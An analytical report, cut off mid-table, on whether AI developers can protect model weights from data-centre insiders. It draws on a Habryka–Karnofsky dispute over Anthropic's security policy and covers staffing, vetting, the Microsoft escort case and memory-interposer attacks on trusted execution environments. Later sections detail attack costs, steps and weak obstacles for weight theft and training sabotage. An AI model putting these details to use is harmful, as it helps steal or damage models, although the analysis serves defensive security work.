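Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber those who did. He clearly had a different test in mind from the one in the footnote. He said he had associated sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded as it was.

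The difference matters most for people at the provider who can reach a machine but have no permission to use what is on it:

| Person | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher with permanent access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded |
| Provider employee with authorised access to the weights | Covered | Excluded |
| Provider technician who can reach the server but has no authorised access | Covered | Covered |
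| Provider executive who orders others to take the weights | Covered | Unclear |

Karnofsky said in later replies that the groups Anthropic promises to protect against include partners' employees, such as technicians, who have physical access to machines but no authorised access to weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he added that this was not his decision to make and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' controls. He guessed that it would be quite difficult for these people to extract the weights, but was not confident of that either.

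Karnofsky's position on the executive is less clear. He first said that Habryka's whole scenario was outside the policy, yet the test he gave later seems to cover an executive who has no authorised access. Habryka suspected that Anthropic might count its providers' top executives as authorised. Karnofsky replied that several of Habryka's statements did not capture what he had meant, and chose not to go through them all. By the end of the exchange, Habryka thought the policy left out hundreds, or perhaps only tens, of people with both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights.

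Both men read the policy as a promise to stop a technician, so the dispute over the word "insider" matters less in that case than it first appears. They disagree about whether Anthropic can keep that promise, which depends on what someone can extract from the hardware.

### After version 2.2

Habryka suggested three ways to fix the policy: an explicit exception for major providers, a different word for the people it excludes, or at least a definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. He had also come to think that such detailed security promises were probably a bad idea, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will reduce risk most.

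Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, requires the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document with its plans for security and other safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had retained almost no meaningful commitments about when it may release a model. He wrote that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument that a release is safe, and decides for itself whether the argument is good.

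A roadmap can still lead to better protection than a fixed rule, particularly if the rule was unrealistic. But it is less useful for knowing whether a provider's technician or executive is covered, because a company can change its plans without breaking a promise.

The change also affects how long existing controls can remain "adequate for now". Karnofsky's case for accepting the risk rested on the capabilities of models at the time. In a 2026 post about the new policy, he wrote that people had generally understood the old one to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached the next set of thresholds, and that he had since gained a better sense of how difficult such protection is. He also reported that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach such capabilities within two years.

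## Who works on site and how they are vetted

In the dispute over Anthropic's policy, estimates of how many people had access to Claude's weights ranged from 50 to 3,000. Published employment figures show roughly how many people work at a data centre, how quickly staff turn over, and how many work for someone other than the operator, but they can't be used to determine how many people have access to any one model's weights.

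### From building site to running data centre

Industry representatives told JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's state legislature, that about 1,500 people are on site at the peak of a data-centre building's construction. Construction usually takes 12 to 18 months. A typical finished building of 250,000 square feet may have about 50 full-time workers, about half of them contractors.

Electricians are the largest group during construction, according to *How Many Jobs Does a Data Center Create?* (Jones, 2026), an article for a recruitment company. Most construction workers leave before any model weights are on site, so they can't steal them. They could still hide a device in a cable duct, or learn the layout and describe it to someone else. Commissioning engineers come towards the end of construction to test the power, cooling and control systems before the servers depend on them.

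On a large AI campus, these phases overlap. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) reports that Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, has been under construction since 2024 and is already operating. Pitcock, a senior vice president at Oracle, writes that more than 8,000 construction workers have worked there so far. Some of them may therefore have worked near halls where accelerators were already running.

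Sites differ, but this is a common division of the work:

| Group | Usual employer | What they can reach | Escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction crews | Building firms and their subcontractors | The whole site before handover, then any unfinished buildings | Rarely, except in running buildings |
| Commissioning engineers | Specialist firms or equipment makers | Power, cooling and control systems | Rarely before handover |
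| Guards | Often a security firm | Most of the building, plus cameras, keys and badges | No |
| Cleaners | Often a cleaning firm | Offices and corridors, sometimes data halls | Often in data halls |
| Power and cooling technicians | The operator or a maintenance firm | Electrical rooms, generators and cooling equipment | Usually only for visiting specialists |
| Hardware repair staff | The provider or a contractor | Open servers, drives, accelerators and management controllers | Usually no |
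| Vendor engineers | The maker of the chips or servers | The machines they have come to repair | Usually yes |
| Tenants' own staff, in colocation | The company renting the space | Their own racks and the shared areas | Varies |

Escorts mostly accompany people who rarely come on site. Guards and repair technicians, who have some of the best access, are there every day and usually work unescorted.

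Guards also control much of the evidence of what everyone else does on site. At Microsoft's data centres, they operate the alarms, cameras and door systems, manage keys and temporary badges, and check equipment entering and leaving. A corrupt guard could help an attacker without touching a server, by letting an accomplice in or ignoring a screen. Microsoft makes this harder by requiring guards to use both a PIN and a badge to take out a key, and by auditing the keys every day.

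### How many people that makes

JLARC's figure of 50 is for an ordinary building. AI campuses are bigger, and forecasts of their staffing vary widely. In Abilene, the main developer promised 57 permanent jobs in return for a tax limit, and Quartz (2026) describes that number as a contractual minimum. The local development corporation expected about 100 skilled jobs from the first phase alone, and Construction Owners, a trade publication, put the number at about 300 for the finished site. Pitcock writes that Oracle's AI sites typically have more than a thousand people as operations grow.

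The job forecast for Oracle's New Mexico campus also doubled. The builders had predicted up to 750 permanent positions, and Pitcock later raised this to as many as 1,500, the Albuquerque Journal reported.

Some of these figures cover one company or one phase, while others cover a whole campus years from now. Companies also have a reason to promise many jobs to a community whose approval they want. None of the figures shows how many people have a badge for the data hall, a number that would be more useful for judging the risk of theft.

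Round-the-clock work increases the number of people with access. Jones writes that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and surveys their operators, recommends having at least one or two qualified operators on site at all times. Keeping two there takes 10 to 12 employees with access, once turnover is included. At night, very few colleagues may be around to notice something odd.

The number of sites matters even more. A developer that served its model from fifty ordinary buildings, for example, would have about 2,500 people working around its machines. Habryka's estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 is therefore believable as a count of people near the hardware, but it is little help in estimating how many of them could open a server.

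### Shortages and turnover

Operators are short of staff, and the problem seems to be getting worse. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53 per cent of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 per cent a year earlier, and that 28 per cent had lost staff to competitors. The most common skills gaps were in electrical work and junior operations, each reported by 38 per cent. Donnellan and colleagues think large AI sites add to the shortage because they need more people and different skills.

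In Uptime Institute's *Operators struggle to retain staff and fill vacant positions* (2024), 69 per cent of operators reported that at least one employee had left in the past year. Of the employees who left, 41 per cent did so within their first two years. Junior and mid-level operations staff, who often do the daily work on the equipment, were the most likely to leave.

Turnover among junior and mid-level operations staff is a bigger problem for colocation companies, which rent out data-centre space, than for companies that run data centres for themselves. In Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025), 44 per cent of colocation companies named these jobs among those with the highest turnover, compared with 27 per cent of the others. Long-serving staff also leave: about three-quarters of those who left data centres that companies run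 for themselves had worked there for three years or more, long enough to know the cameras and routines well.

These surveys cover data centres of every kind, most of which are not AI sites. They also measure how many operators have lost staff, not what share of the workforce leaves. Even at a moderate turnover of a quarter of staff a year, about 150 people would have held a site's 75 posts within four years. The operator would have to screen every new arrival and make sure that every leaver's access had ended.

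Many operators fill staffing gaps with contractors. In the 2024 survey, 52 per cent of contractors and temporary staffing agencies said they had hired more people than the year before, compared with 35 per cent of owners and operators.

### Why outsourcing changes the risk

One contractor can work for many operators. Salute, which entered the data-centre market by providing physical security, serves 80 per cent of data-centre operators worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). The article gives no source for this figure, and no independent count appears to confirm it.

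Even if the claim were correct, it wouldn't show that Salute's employees work in 80 per cent of data centres, let alone that they can reach the servers, because an operator could count as a customer after buying any service at a single site. Salute does provide guards and security technology, from early construction to daily operation. If a contractor of this kind screened its staff badly, several operators could have the same weakness.

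Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises organisations on physical security and on the risks from their own workers. It counts anyone who misuses legitimate access as an insider, including contractors, suppliers and customers. *People risks for owners* (2023), its guidance for data-centre operators, notes that third parties employ many of the people on site and lists reasons why these workers may present a different risk.

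Operators often need contractors quickly, so they may be tempted to skip vetting, particularly for short jobs. The shortage of electricians and technicians probably adds to this temptation.

Contractors can also have irregular incomes, which gives some of them a motive to accept money for access. A contractor may feel more loyal to another company, feel left out of the team on site, or work for a competitor at the same time. When someone moves between departments, the new department may not know which security restrictions apply to them.

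Renewals can turn a six-month contract into years of work with little or no further screening. The original check does not cover debts the contractor has since run up, or a foreign intelligence officer who has since befriended them. The firm that employs the contractor may not offer support or monitoring either, so there may be no manager who would notice such changes.

NPSA's list is useful mainly for showing which ordinary safeguards can be missing when another firm employs the worker, such as regular reviews and a manager who knows them. It is not evidence that contractors steal more often than employees, who also have debts and grievances, and NPSA does not estimate how much these factors increase the risk.

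NPSA therefore recommends using the same personnel security measures for contractors as for employees. If an operator can't, it should assess whether it has to lower the standard and what it could do instead. NPSA also recommends matching the depth of screening to the job and carrying out new checks when someone changes roles. Because people change after they join, it recommends continued monitoring through line managers, repeated vetting, computer logs and a confidential way to report concerns.

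NPSA's *People risks for users* (2023), the companion guidance for customers, tells them to seek assurance that the operator screens people who may gain access to their critical assets. This is sensible advice for an AI developer, but hard to follow completely. If the operator hires a security firm, for example, the guards work for a company that has no contract with the developer.

### What the large providers say they do

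Microsoft publishes enough detail for a rough comparison with NPSA's advice. These are the standard checks that Microsoft lists, as far as local law allows them:

| Check | Microsoft's employees | Suppliers' staff |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal record, up to seven years | Yes | Yes |
| Sanctions lists | Yes | Yes |
| Highest academic qualification | Yes | Not listed |
| Five years of employment history | Yes | Not listed |

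On paper, the two groups get different checks. The missing employment history check could matter, because an unexplained gap or an invented job can reveal to an employer that an applicant has lied about their past. Neither list covers debts or contacts with foreign governments, so the checks are not designed to find some of the motives that worry NPSA.

Microsoft relies only partly on suppliers to vet the contractors they employ. In the United States, the supplier uses Microsoft's preferred screening company, which confirms to Microsoft that the check met Microsoft's standard. In countries without that arrangement, the supplier must state in writing that it has done the screening. This gives weaker assurance because the supplier is vouching for its own work.

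Microsoft also partly addresses the problem of old checks. US employees who maintain its online services must pass an additional background check and renew it at least every two years to keep their access, according to Microsoft's *Personnel management overview*. For some roles, a supplier may have to show that its worker has passed this check too, but only certain placements require periodic re-screening of suppliers' staff.

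AWS has published more about access than about vetting. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, an approved AWS employee has to request access for an outside worker, give a business reason, and specify which layer of the building the person needs and for how long. The access ends when that time runs out. AWS staff escort anyone who has a visitor badge.

Whether someone is escorted seems to depend on their badge, not their employer. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes giving data-centre access to employees and contractors who need it, but specifies continual escorts only for visitors. A long-term contractor with a regular badge might therefore work alone.

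Microsoft relies heavily on searches and cameras inside the building. Everyone entering or leaving the data hall goes through a full-body metal detector, only approved devices may go in, and cameras cover the front and back of every rack. Microsoft reviews the access list every quarter. These measures guard against anyone carrying out a drive, whoever employs them. But Microsoft promises to keep recordings for at least 90 days, so the video might be gone if someone discovered a theft a year later.

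Equipment that leaves the building passes to other firms. Microsoft hires outside companies to transport and destroy storage media, which are sealed in containers and inventoried at each end of the trip. It requires some equipment to be destroyed on site. AWS says it keeps control of media that held customer data until it has securely wiped or destroyed them.

These are the companies' own descriptions, though outside auditors test some of the controls. AWS says auditors may review camera footage and try the electronic doors. The descriptions come from two of the largest and most experienced providers, so they are little help in judging a young AI cloud company in a leased building.

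### Maintenance from another country

Some of the people who maintain a data centre's computers never enter it. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department.

The department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for Microsoft, said hiring enough Americans to do the maintenance would have been too expensive. The company instead used "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances who acted as intermediaries between the foreign engineers and the government's systems.

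An engineer in China who took on a repair would file a request, and an escort would pick it up. The two met on a video call, and the engineer sent commands for the escort to enter into the system. This let the engineer control what the system did without logging in.

The escorts often could not judge the commands. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied them, required a clearance but only preferred technical skills in an advertisement for a job starting at $18 an hour. One of its escorts said that a team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," the escort said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not recognise a malicious program with a harmless name, although he thought the possible damage was limited.

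Microsoft said its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, the escorts had specific training, and requests went through an internal review process called Lockbox. A former vice president, Pradeep Nair, pointed to audit logs and other safeguards and considered the remaining risk minimal. Logs can identify who did something, but they don't necessarily prevent it. The escort expected someone to catch a malicious update, but didn't know whether they would catch it before it did damage.

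ProPublica documented weak supervision but reported no proven case of an engineer misusing the arrangement. It wrote that it was difficult to know whether this had happened.

Within days, Microsoft announced that engineering teams in China no longer supported the Defense Department's cloud. It then said it was taking similar steps for a separate government cloud used by parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. In August, the Pentagon sent the company a letter of concern, began an investigation and ordered an outside audit. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the escort system to the government, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China.

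Pentagon rules issued in September 2025 allowed only personnel from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems. They required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they supervise, and logs to identify people and the commands they ran. A law signed in December 2025 required the Defense Secretary to bar people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to these systems, and required a briefing to Congress by June 2026. When ProPublica reported on the law, the Pentagon did not answer its question about the status of the investigation and audit.

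These changes protect the Pentagon but not a provider's commercial customers. AWS and Oracle told ProPublica that they did not use staff in China for US federal work, and Google said its public-sector business had no digital escort programme. None of these replies covers the maintenance of commercial services that run AI models.

The case involved government data rather than model weights, but escorts in a data hall can also be unqualified. US federal guidelines for on-site maintenance had already recommended that escorts be cleared and technically qualified. A guard who accompanies a vendor's engineer can check that the engineer opened the right rack, but probably can't tell whether the new circuit board is the right one.

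### Why the headcount matters

If each person with access had a 0.01 per cent (one in 10,000) chance per year of agreeing to help a thief, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one case among *n* people in a given year would be 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. The midpoints of the two estimates in the dispute over Claude are 75 and 2,500 people, which give chances of about 0.75 per cent and 22 per cent.

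The rate is invented, and nobody has published a reliable one for data-centre staff, but the comparison shows why operators care about both screening and headcount. Halving either the headcount, from 2,500 to 1,250, or the rate, through better screening, would cut the result to about 12 per cent.

The chances are not independent, though, because people who work for the same agency go through the same checks, and one corrupt worker can recruit a friend. As an extreme case, suppose the 2,500 people worked in fifty teams of fifty, and each team always turned together. With the same rate per person, the chance of at least one case in a year would fall to about 0.5 per cent. But a case would involve fifty people, and precautions that rely on colleagues watching each other would fail.

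An intelligence service trying to recruit an insider looks for someone with useful access and a weakness, and a larger workforce gives it more people to choose from. The formula doesn't account for these differences between workers. It counts a cleaner and a repair technician equally, although only the technician has a normal reason to open a server.

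## What a person at the rack could obtain

A repair technician has a normal reason to open a server, but would still have to extract readable weights from it to steal the model. How hard that is depends on where the weights are at the time and what protects them there.

### Storage, links and computation

Encryption protects stored weights well, and checkpoint storage depends heavily on it. But anyone who can use the decryption key can read the files, so encryption protects against the provider's administrators only if the developer prevents them from using the key.

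When weights travel over a network, the sender encrypts them and the receiver decrypts them, so somebody who taps the cable learns little.

Weights in use are the hardest to protect, because a chip has to decrypt numbers before it can multiply them at a practical speed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's security features, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain that an accelerator can only process code and data that are unencrypted in its memory. The accelerator reads the weights from that memory every time the model runs, and according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing the theft of deployed models, encrypting the memory would slow each read far too much.

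*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends confidential computing for this problem. Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-protected areas of a processor that are meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator.

### How a trusted execution environment works

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with a temporary key that the provider's hypervisor never receives, so the data is readable only inside the processor. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as a separation of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

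The customer is usually far away and can't see whether the machine really has this protection. Attestation is meant to let the customer check remotely. Suppose a developer wants to load its model onto a rented server. When the server starts, the processor records a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs a report of it with a key that only a genuine chip should have. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

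An accelerator produces its own report. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each accelerator during manufacture, and only a security processor inside the chip can use it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the accelerator releases session keys only after the whole chain of reports has passed the check.

The developer has to trust somebody at every step:

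| Step | Who or what the developer has to trust |
|---|---|
| The chip maker builds the processor and gives it a secret key | The chip maker, to build the chip as described and guard its own signing keys |
| The processor records and signs a report of its software | The chip's hardware and low-level software, to report correctly |
| The developer checks the report and sends the decryption key | Its own checking software, and the processor's secret key still being secret |
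| The processor runs the model | The software inside the TEE, and whoever houses the machine, not to attack the hardware |

The last row matters most for this dispute. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on many servers, explicitly assumes that whoever houses the machine will not attack the chips or memory. In a large cloud, that is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor. The design therefore guards against the provider's software but depends on the provider's staff not to tamper with the hardware. This makes sense if the attacker is a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor or an administrator working remotely, but it doesn't help against a team from the provider that can open the server.

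### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Server memory comes on modules that plug into slots. An interposer is a small device that sits between a module and its slot, where it can observe or alter the signals passing between them.

The idea is not new. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, showed that someone with physical access could learn secrets by watching which parts of memory a protected program used. Earlier work put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that the attacks needed a laboratory and expensive instruments. Three attacks that researchers published in autumn 2025 were far cheaper:

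| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Access needed | Physical access to the server's memory | Physical access to the server's memory | Physical access to the server's memory, and control of its operating system |
| Equipment cost | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Main result | Reading and altering protected memory | Extraction of an attestation key | Extraction of attestation keys and other secret keys on current servers |
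| Chip makers' reply | Outside what Intel promises to resist; neither company appeared concerned | Outside what Intel promises to resist | Outside what Intel and AMD promise to resist; AMD plans no fix |

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the chip makers' names for their TEEs. SGX protects part of a program, while the other two protect a whole virtual machine, so they are closer to what a developer would use for a large model.

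Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM device. They wrote on their website about the attack that the device behaves normally while the server starts, passes all the trust checks, and can then be switched to redirect protected memory addresses (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Intel confirmed that this let the team read and write memory that SGX was supposed to protect.

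Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that their device only listens, and that they could build it from second-hand electronics. They still obtained the key that SGX uses for attestation. Both attacks worked on Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, which left some hope that newer machines were safe.

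In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the WireTap attack to the newer DDR5 memory and took an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update and Intel's highest trust rating. Anyone with this key can sign a false report for any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, states that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that a forged report full of nonsensical measurements still passed at the highest rating.

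The team also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run accelerator workloads without TEE protection and still pass Nvidia's check. A developer that relied on attestation alone could therefore send its decryption key to an unprotected machine. Attestation would help much less than it first appears to in Habryka's scenario, where a provider redirects the developer's request to a machine the provider chose.

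### Why a software update won't fix it

All three attacks exploit the deterministic memory encryption used by current server TEEs, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can't read the data directly but can recognise when it repeats. If the data is predictable and repeats often enough, the observer can work out what it is.

Intel's earlier design for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, which prevented this. But it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, and servers needed up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards TEEs that run with very little slowdown but are less resistant to physical attacks.

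Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update to the processor's internal software can't change the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) says that a fix requires new hardware, so this weakness remains in the processors that data centres already own.

In their replies to the research, Intel and AMD do not dispute that the attack works, but both treat such physical attacks as out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change Intel's earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same of AMD's position and announces no plans for a fix.

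Both chip makers had reasonably stated limits before the attacks, but this leaves a gap that no company clearly takes responsibility for. Cloud customers are told that the chip will keep their data secret from the provider, while the chip maker relies on the provider to keep attackers away from the chip. KU Leuven said of its own results that the promise of protection from the cloud provider doesn't fully hold up in practice.

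Some users of TEEs now check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. These checks make it much harder to pass off a computer in someone's garage as a protected server. They suit the cryptocurrency networks that Chuang and colleagues attacked, where strangers can supply the machines. They do little against an insider, whose machine is in the data centre and whose processor may already be on the list.

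Locking the data hall wouldn't prevent every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone. The result is narrower than TEE.fail because Milan is an older generation of processor.

### What accelerators add

Most of a frontier model's computation runs on accelerators, but the three attacks of 2025 targeted the CPUs next to them. Nvidia added a confidential mode to its Hopper generation of accelerators, which includes the H100, and extended it in Blackwell, the next generation.

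In this mode, the accelerator and the TEE on the host processor encrypt everything that passes between them. The encryption changes with each message, so identical data looks different every time. The receiver can also detect changes to a message. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) calls it "unacceptable" for the same message to produce the same encrypted data. The researchers found this weakness in the host processor's memory encryption.

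Data passing between accelerators is unencrypted when eight Hopper chips work together in Nvidia's protected mode. An answer in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose this data. It adds that suitable monitoring equipment may be hard to find because the link is proprietary, and that tapping the link would probably require altering the circuit board and might cause errors that the user notices. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt these links.

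The weights are in memory chips inside the same package as the accelerator. Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts this memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says it does, but was written without access to a Blackwell chip in confidential mode. The newer *CloakLM* says the weights are stored unencrypted and the chip only controls which programs may read them. CloakLM's account fits better with the speed at which accelerators must read their weights, and it is the safer assumption for a developer.

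Weights stored unencrypted in memory inside the chip package are still much harder to reach than weights in a memory module in a slot. Gu and colleagues explain that an attacker would have to open the package and probe dense internal connections, with a high chance of destroying the chip. They list this among the sophisticated attacks that Nvidia does not promise to protect against.

The weak point is the host processor. Its TEE handles the weights on their way to the accelerator and also sets up and controls the accelerator's protection, so anyone who breaks the TEE undermines that protection too. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues similarly write that memory isolation and code verification on Blackwell depend on a TEE in the host processor, and that the accelerator should control both itself.

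They also write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. This is accurate for Intel and AMD but too broad for Nvidia. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, by which they mean that interposers on the memory or the link can't leak data. But Nvidia leaves protecting the host's memory to the processor makers, who say they do not defend against interposers. TEE.fail, which appeared two months after the white paper, showed that the goal was not being met.

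What a person at the rack could obtain also depends on the age and settings of the equipment. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, in September 2025 only Microsoft and Google offered H100s in confidential mode as a regular service, and no cloud provider offered Blackwell chips that way. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) listed Blackwell only in a single-accelerator mode, although its white paper described a mode for up to eight accelerators. By August 2026, researchers were measuring the speed of Blackwell systems with encrypted links between accelerators.

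Speed is a weak reason to leave the mode off. The survey cited above reports a slowdown of under 7 per cent on a model with 8 billion weights and almost none on one with 70 billion. Frontier models are much larger and run across many servers, so their slowdown could differ.

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, one more than three eight-accelerator servers hold. Nvidia's multi-accelerator mode covers at most eight accelerators, so the developer has to encrypt the traffic between servers separately.

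Outsiders also have trouble checking any of this, so a developer that relies on this protection has to trust much of it without verification. Nvidia has published few specifications and keeps most of the relevant software closed, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how its system works from patents, experiments and intercepted messages. They reported their security findings to the company.

### Side channels and management controllers

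A side channel leaks information indirectly, such as through a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic signals. Researchers had reconstructed AI models by watching traffic between processors and accelerators before encryption became available on those links. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports newer physical attacks on language models, but says that most if not all involved ordinary chips. Side channels tend to leak information slowly, so they are better suited to stealing a short key or details of a model's design than terabytes of weights.

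Management controllers are a more obvious risk on servers without confidential computing. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a technician who logs in to a controller can get full access to everything in the server, which could be catastrophic if the wrong person did so. In confidential mode, Nvidia's accelerators block every route from the controller to customer data and report only the health of the card. They also disable a connection that engineers normally use for debugging. Confidential mode therefore removes one of the easiest ways for operations staff to reach a model.

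### From the laboratory to a stolen model

Even the weakest attacker on RAND's scale could afford the equipment for these three attacks. But none of the teams reported stealing a frontier model's weights, and The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. An attacker who wanted to go further would face several obstacles, some stronger than others.

The figure of 15 minutes at the machine probably doesn't include building the equipment, opening the server or preparing its software. Someone also has to take the server out of service, which the developer's software would detect. But hardware faults are frequent in large clusters, so an outage would raise suspicion only if somebody compared it with the repair records.

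A thief would have to get measuring instruments past searches like Microsoft's, and would be conspicuous on camera while using them on an open server. A small device that stays inside the server would be less conspicuous, and a guard who watched someone fit it might not recognise it. *TEE Anchor* says that guarded data centres are more resistant to these attacks. That is surely right for outsiders, but guarding helps less against people who are there to repair servers.

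Chuang and colleagues had to modify the server's operating system as well as its hardware. A technician with no account on the server couldn't do this alone, and restrictions like those in Amazon's Nitro System are designed to ensure that technicians don't have one. The theft would therefore require either two insiders or one with both kinds of access, which large providers try to keep separate.

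TEE.fail is a poor way to copy a model directly, because it could observe only one of at least 16 memory channels on the Intel server and works by recognising predictable data, which trained weights mostly are not. The model in the earlier example is large enough to be divided among at least 25 H100s, so taking the weights from the accelerators would mean attacking all of them.

Splitting a running model across many accelerators is a strong defence against direct copying of its weights, but it does little to prevent harm from stolen keys. A typical attestation key is 32 bytes long, about 60 billion times smaller than two terabytes of weights. Someone who could use a stolen key to decrypt a stored copy of the weights, or to persuade the developer to release one, would not need to copy them from the accelerators.

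**Skill.** Chuang and colleagues say that computer hobbyists could carry out their attack. Hobbyists may be able to build the device, but the researchers also had to work out undocumented details of how the processor arranges its memory. Adapting the attack to a provider's custom servers would probably take more of this work. Publication makes later attempts easier, and a well-funded intelligence service could hire the necessary specialists.

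These obstacles are fairly strong against one dishonest technician but much weaker against a team that the provider has authorised. Such a team could schedule the outage, explain the work to the guards, change the operating system and take as long as it liked. It would still have to get past the accelerators' physical protection and any checks that the developer runs independently.

### Sabotage is easier

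TEEs are meant to keep data secret and unaltered, but they don't guarantee that the machine keeps running. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the host can interrupt the service at will, and Nvidia lists such attacks as out of scope. A person at the rack can stop a training run by disconnecting the power, without breaking any encryption.

Checkpoints limit the damage from a simple interruption. If the software saves a checkpoint every half hour, a power cut sets the work back by at most half an hour plus the time it takes to restart. Breaking equipment that takes months to replace does far more harm and still requires no knowledge of AI. A former special forces operator described a cheap attack of this kind, on a single component, to Gladstone AI.

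Covert sabotage is harder than unplugging a machine but may be easier than theft. The Battering RAM attack could corrupt encrypted memory or replace it with an older version. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says that the hardware in a TEE detects such tampering. Chuang and colleagues disagree, writing that the move to server TEEs removed these guarantees. The Battering RAM results support Chuang and colleagues on SGX and SEV-SNP but don't settle the question for TDX, which the attack did not target.

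Random corruption would more likely crash a training run or produce visibly bad results than create a defect useful to a saboteur. To make the model fail in a particular way, a saboteur would need to know a lot about the training software, and would probably do better to tamper with the data or code. Unexplained errors could be enough if the aim were only to waste a rival's time, since engineers might spend weeks looking for a software fault before opening a server.

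### Which claims hold up

A commenter told Habryka that being near a system is different from having access to it, and this is true for most people in a data centre. Cleaners, guards and electricians can't read a model's weights just by being near the rack, and neither can a repair technician who has no control over the software. If the provider restricts administrators as strictly as Amazon says it does, stealing a model usually takes several people or a rare combination of access and skill.

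Modern hardware cannot be relied on to keep out the provider itself, so the stronger version of the defence fails. Cheap physical attacks have broken the TEEs of both major makers of server processors, and both companies say they never promised protection against such attacks. Chuang and colleagues tell users that they "must ensure they trust their cloud". For a developer that rents its machines, this is close to Habryka's claim that the developer's protection is at most as good as its provider's.

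Habryka claims more specifically that a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited physical access could extract the unencrypted weights from a typical rack. This is plausible but unproven. There is good evidence that attackers can extract secrets from the host's memory, but much less that they can extract them from the accelerators. Getting from a stolen key to a complete model may also be harder than "mildly sophisticated" implies, particularly if the developer uses confidential mode, keeps its own list of approved machines and investigates unexplained outages.

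Karnofsky guessed that a partner's technicians would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, and said he wasn't confident. Research from the past year is compatible with that guess for a technician acting alone, but gives less support to the idea that the same difficulty would stop a whole company. A developer could learn more by hiring a team to attack one of its own racks at a provider's site, with the model loaded and all the usual protections on.

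## How location and ownership change the risk

The obstacles that would hold back a lone technician would do much less to stop a team with the provider's approval, and a government can sometimes order a provider to give that approval. A data centre's location and ownership affect who can give such orders, who else is allowed into the building and who would investigate a theft. Location also affects the risk of military attack.

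### Four kinds of site

Contracts vary, but control is usually divided roughly like this:

| Setting | Who controls the doors | Who employs the technicians | Whose law can compel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's dedicated site | The developer, or an operator working for it | The developer or the operator, plus equipment vendors | The site's country and the home countries of the developer and operator |
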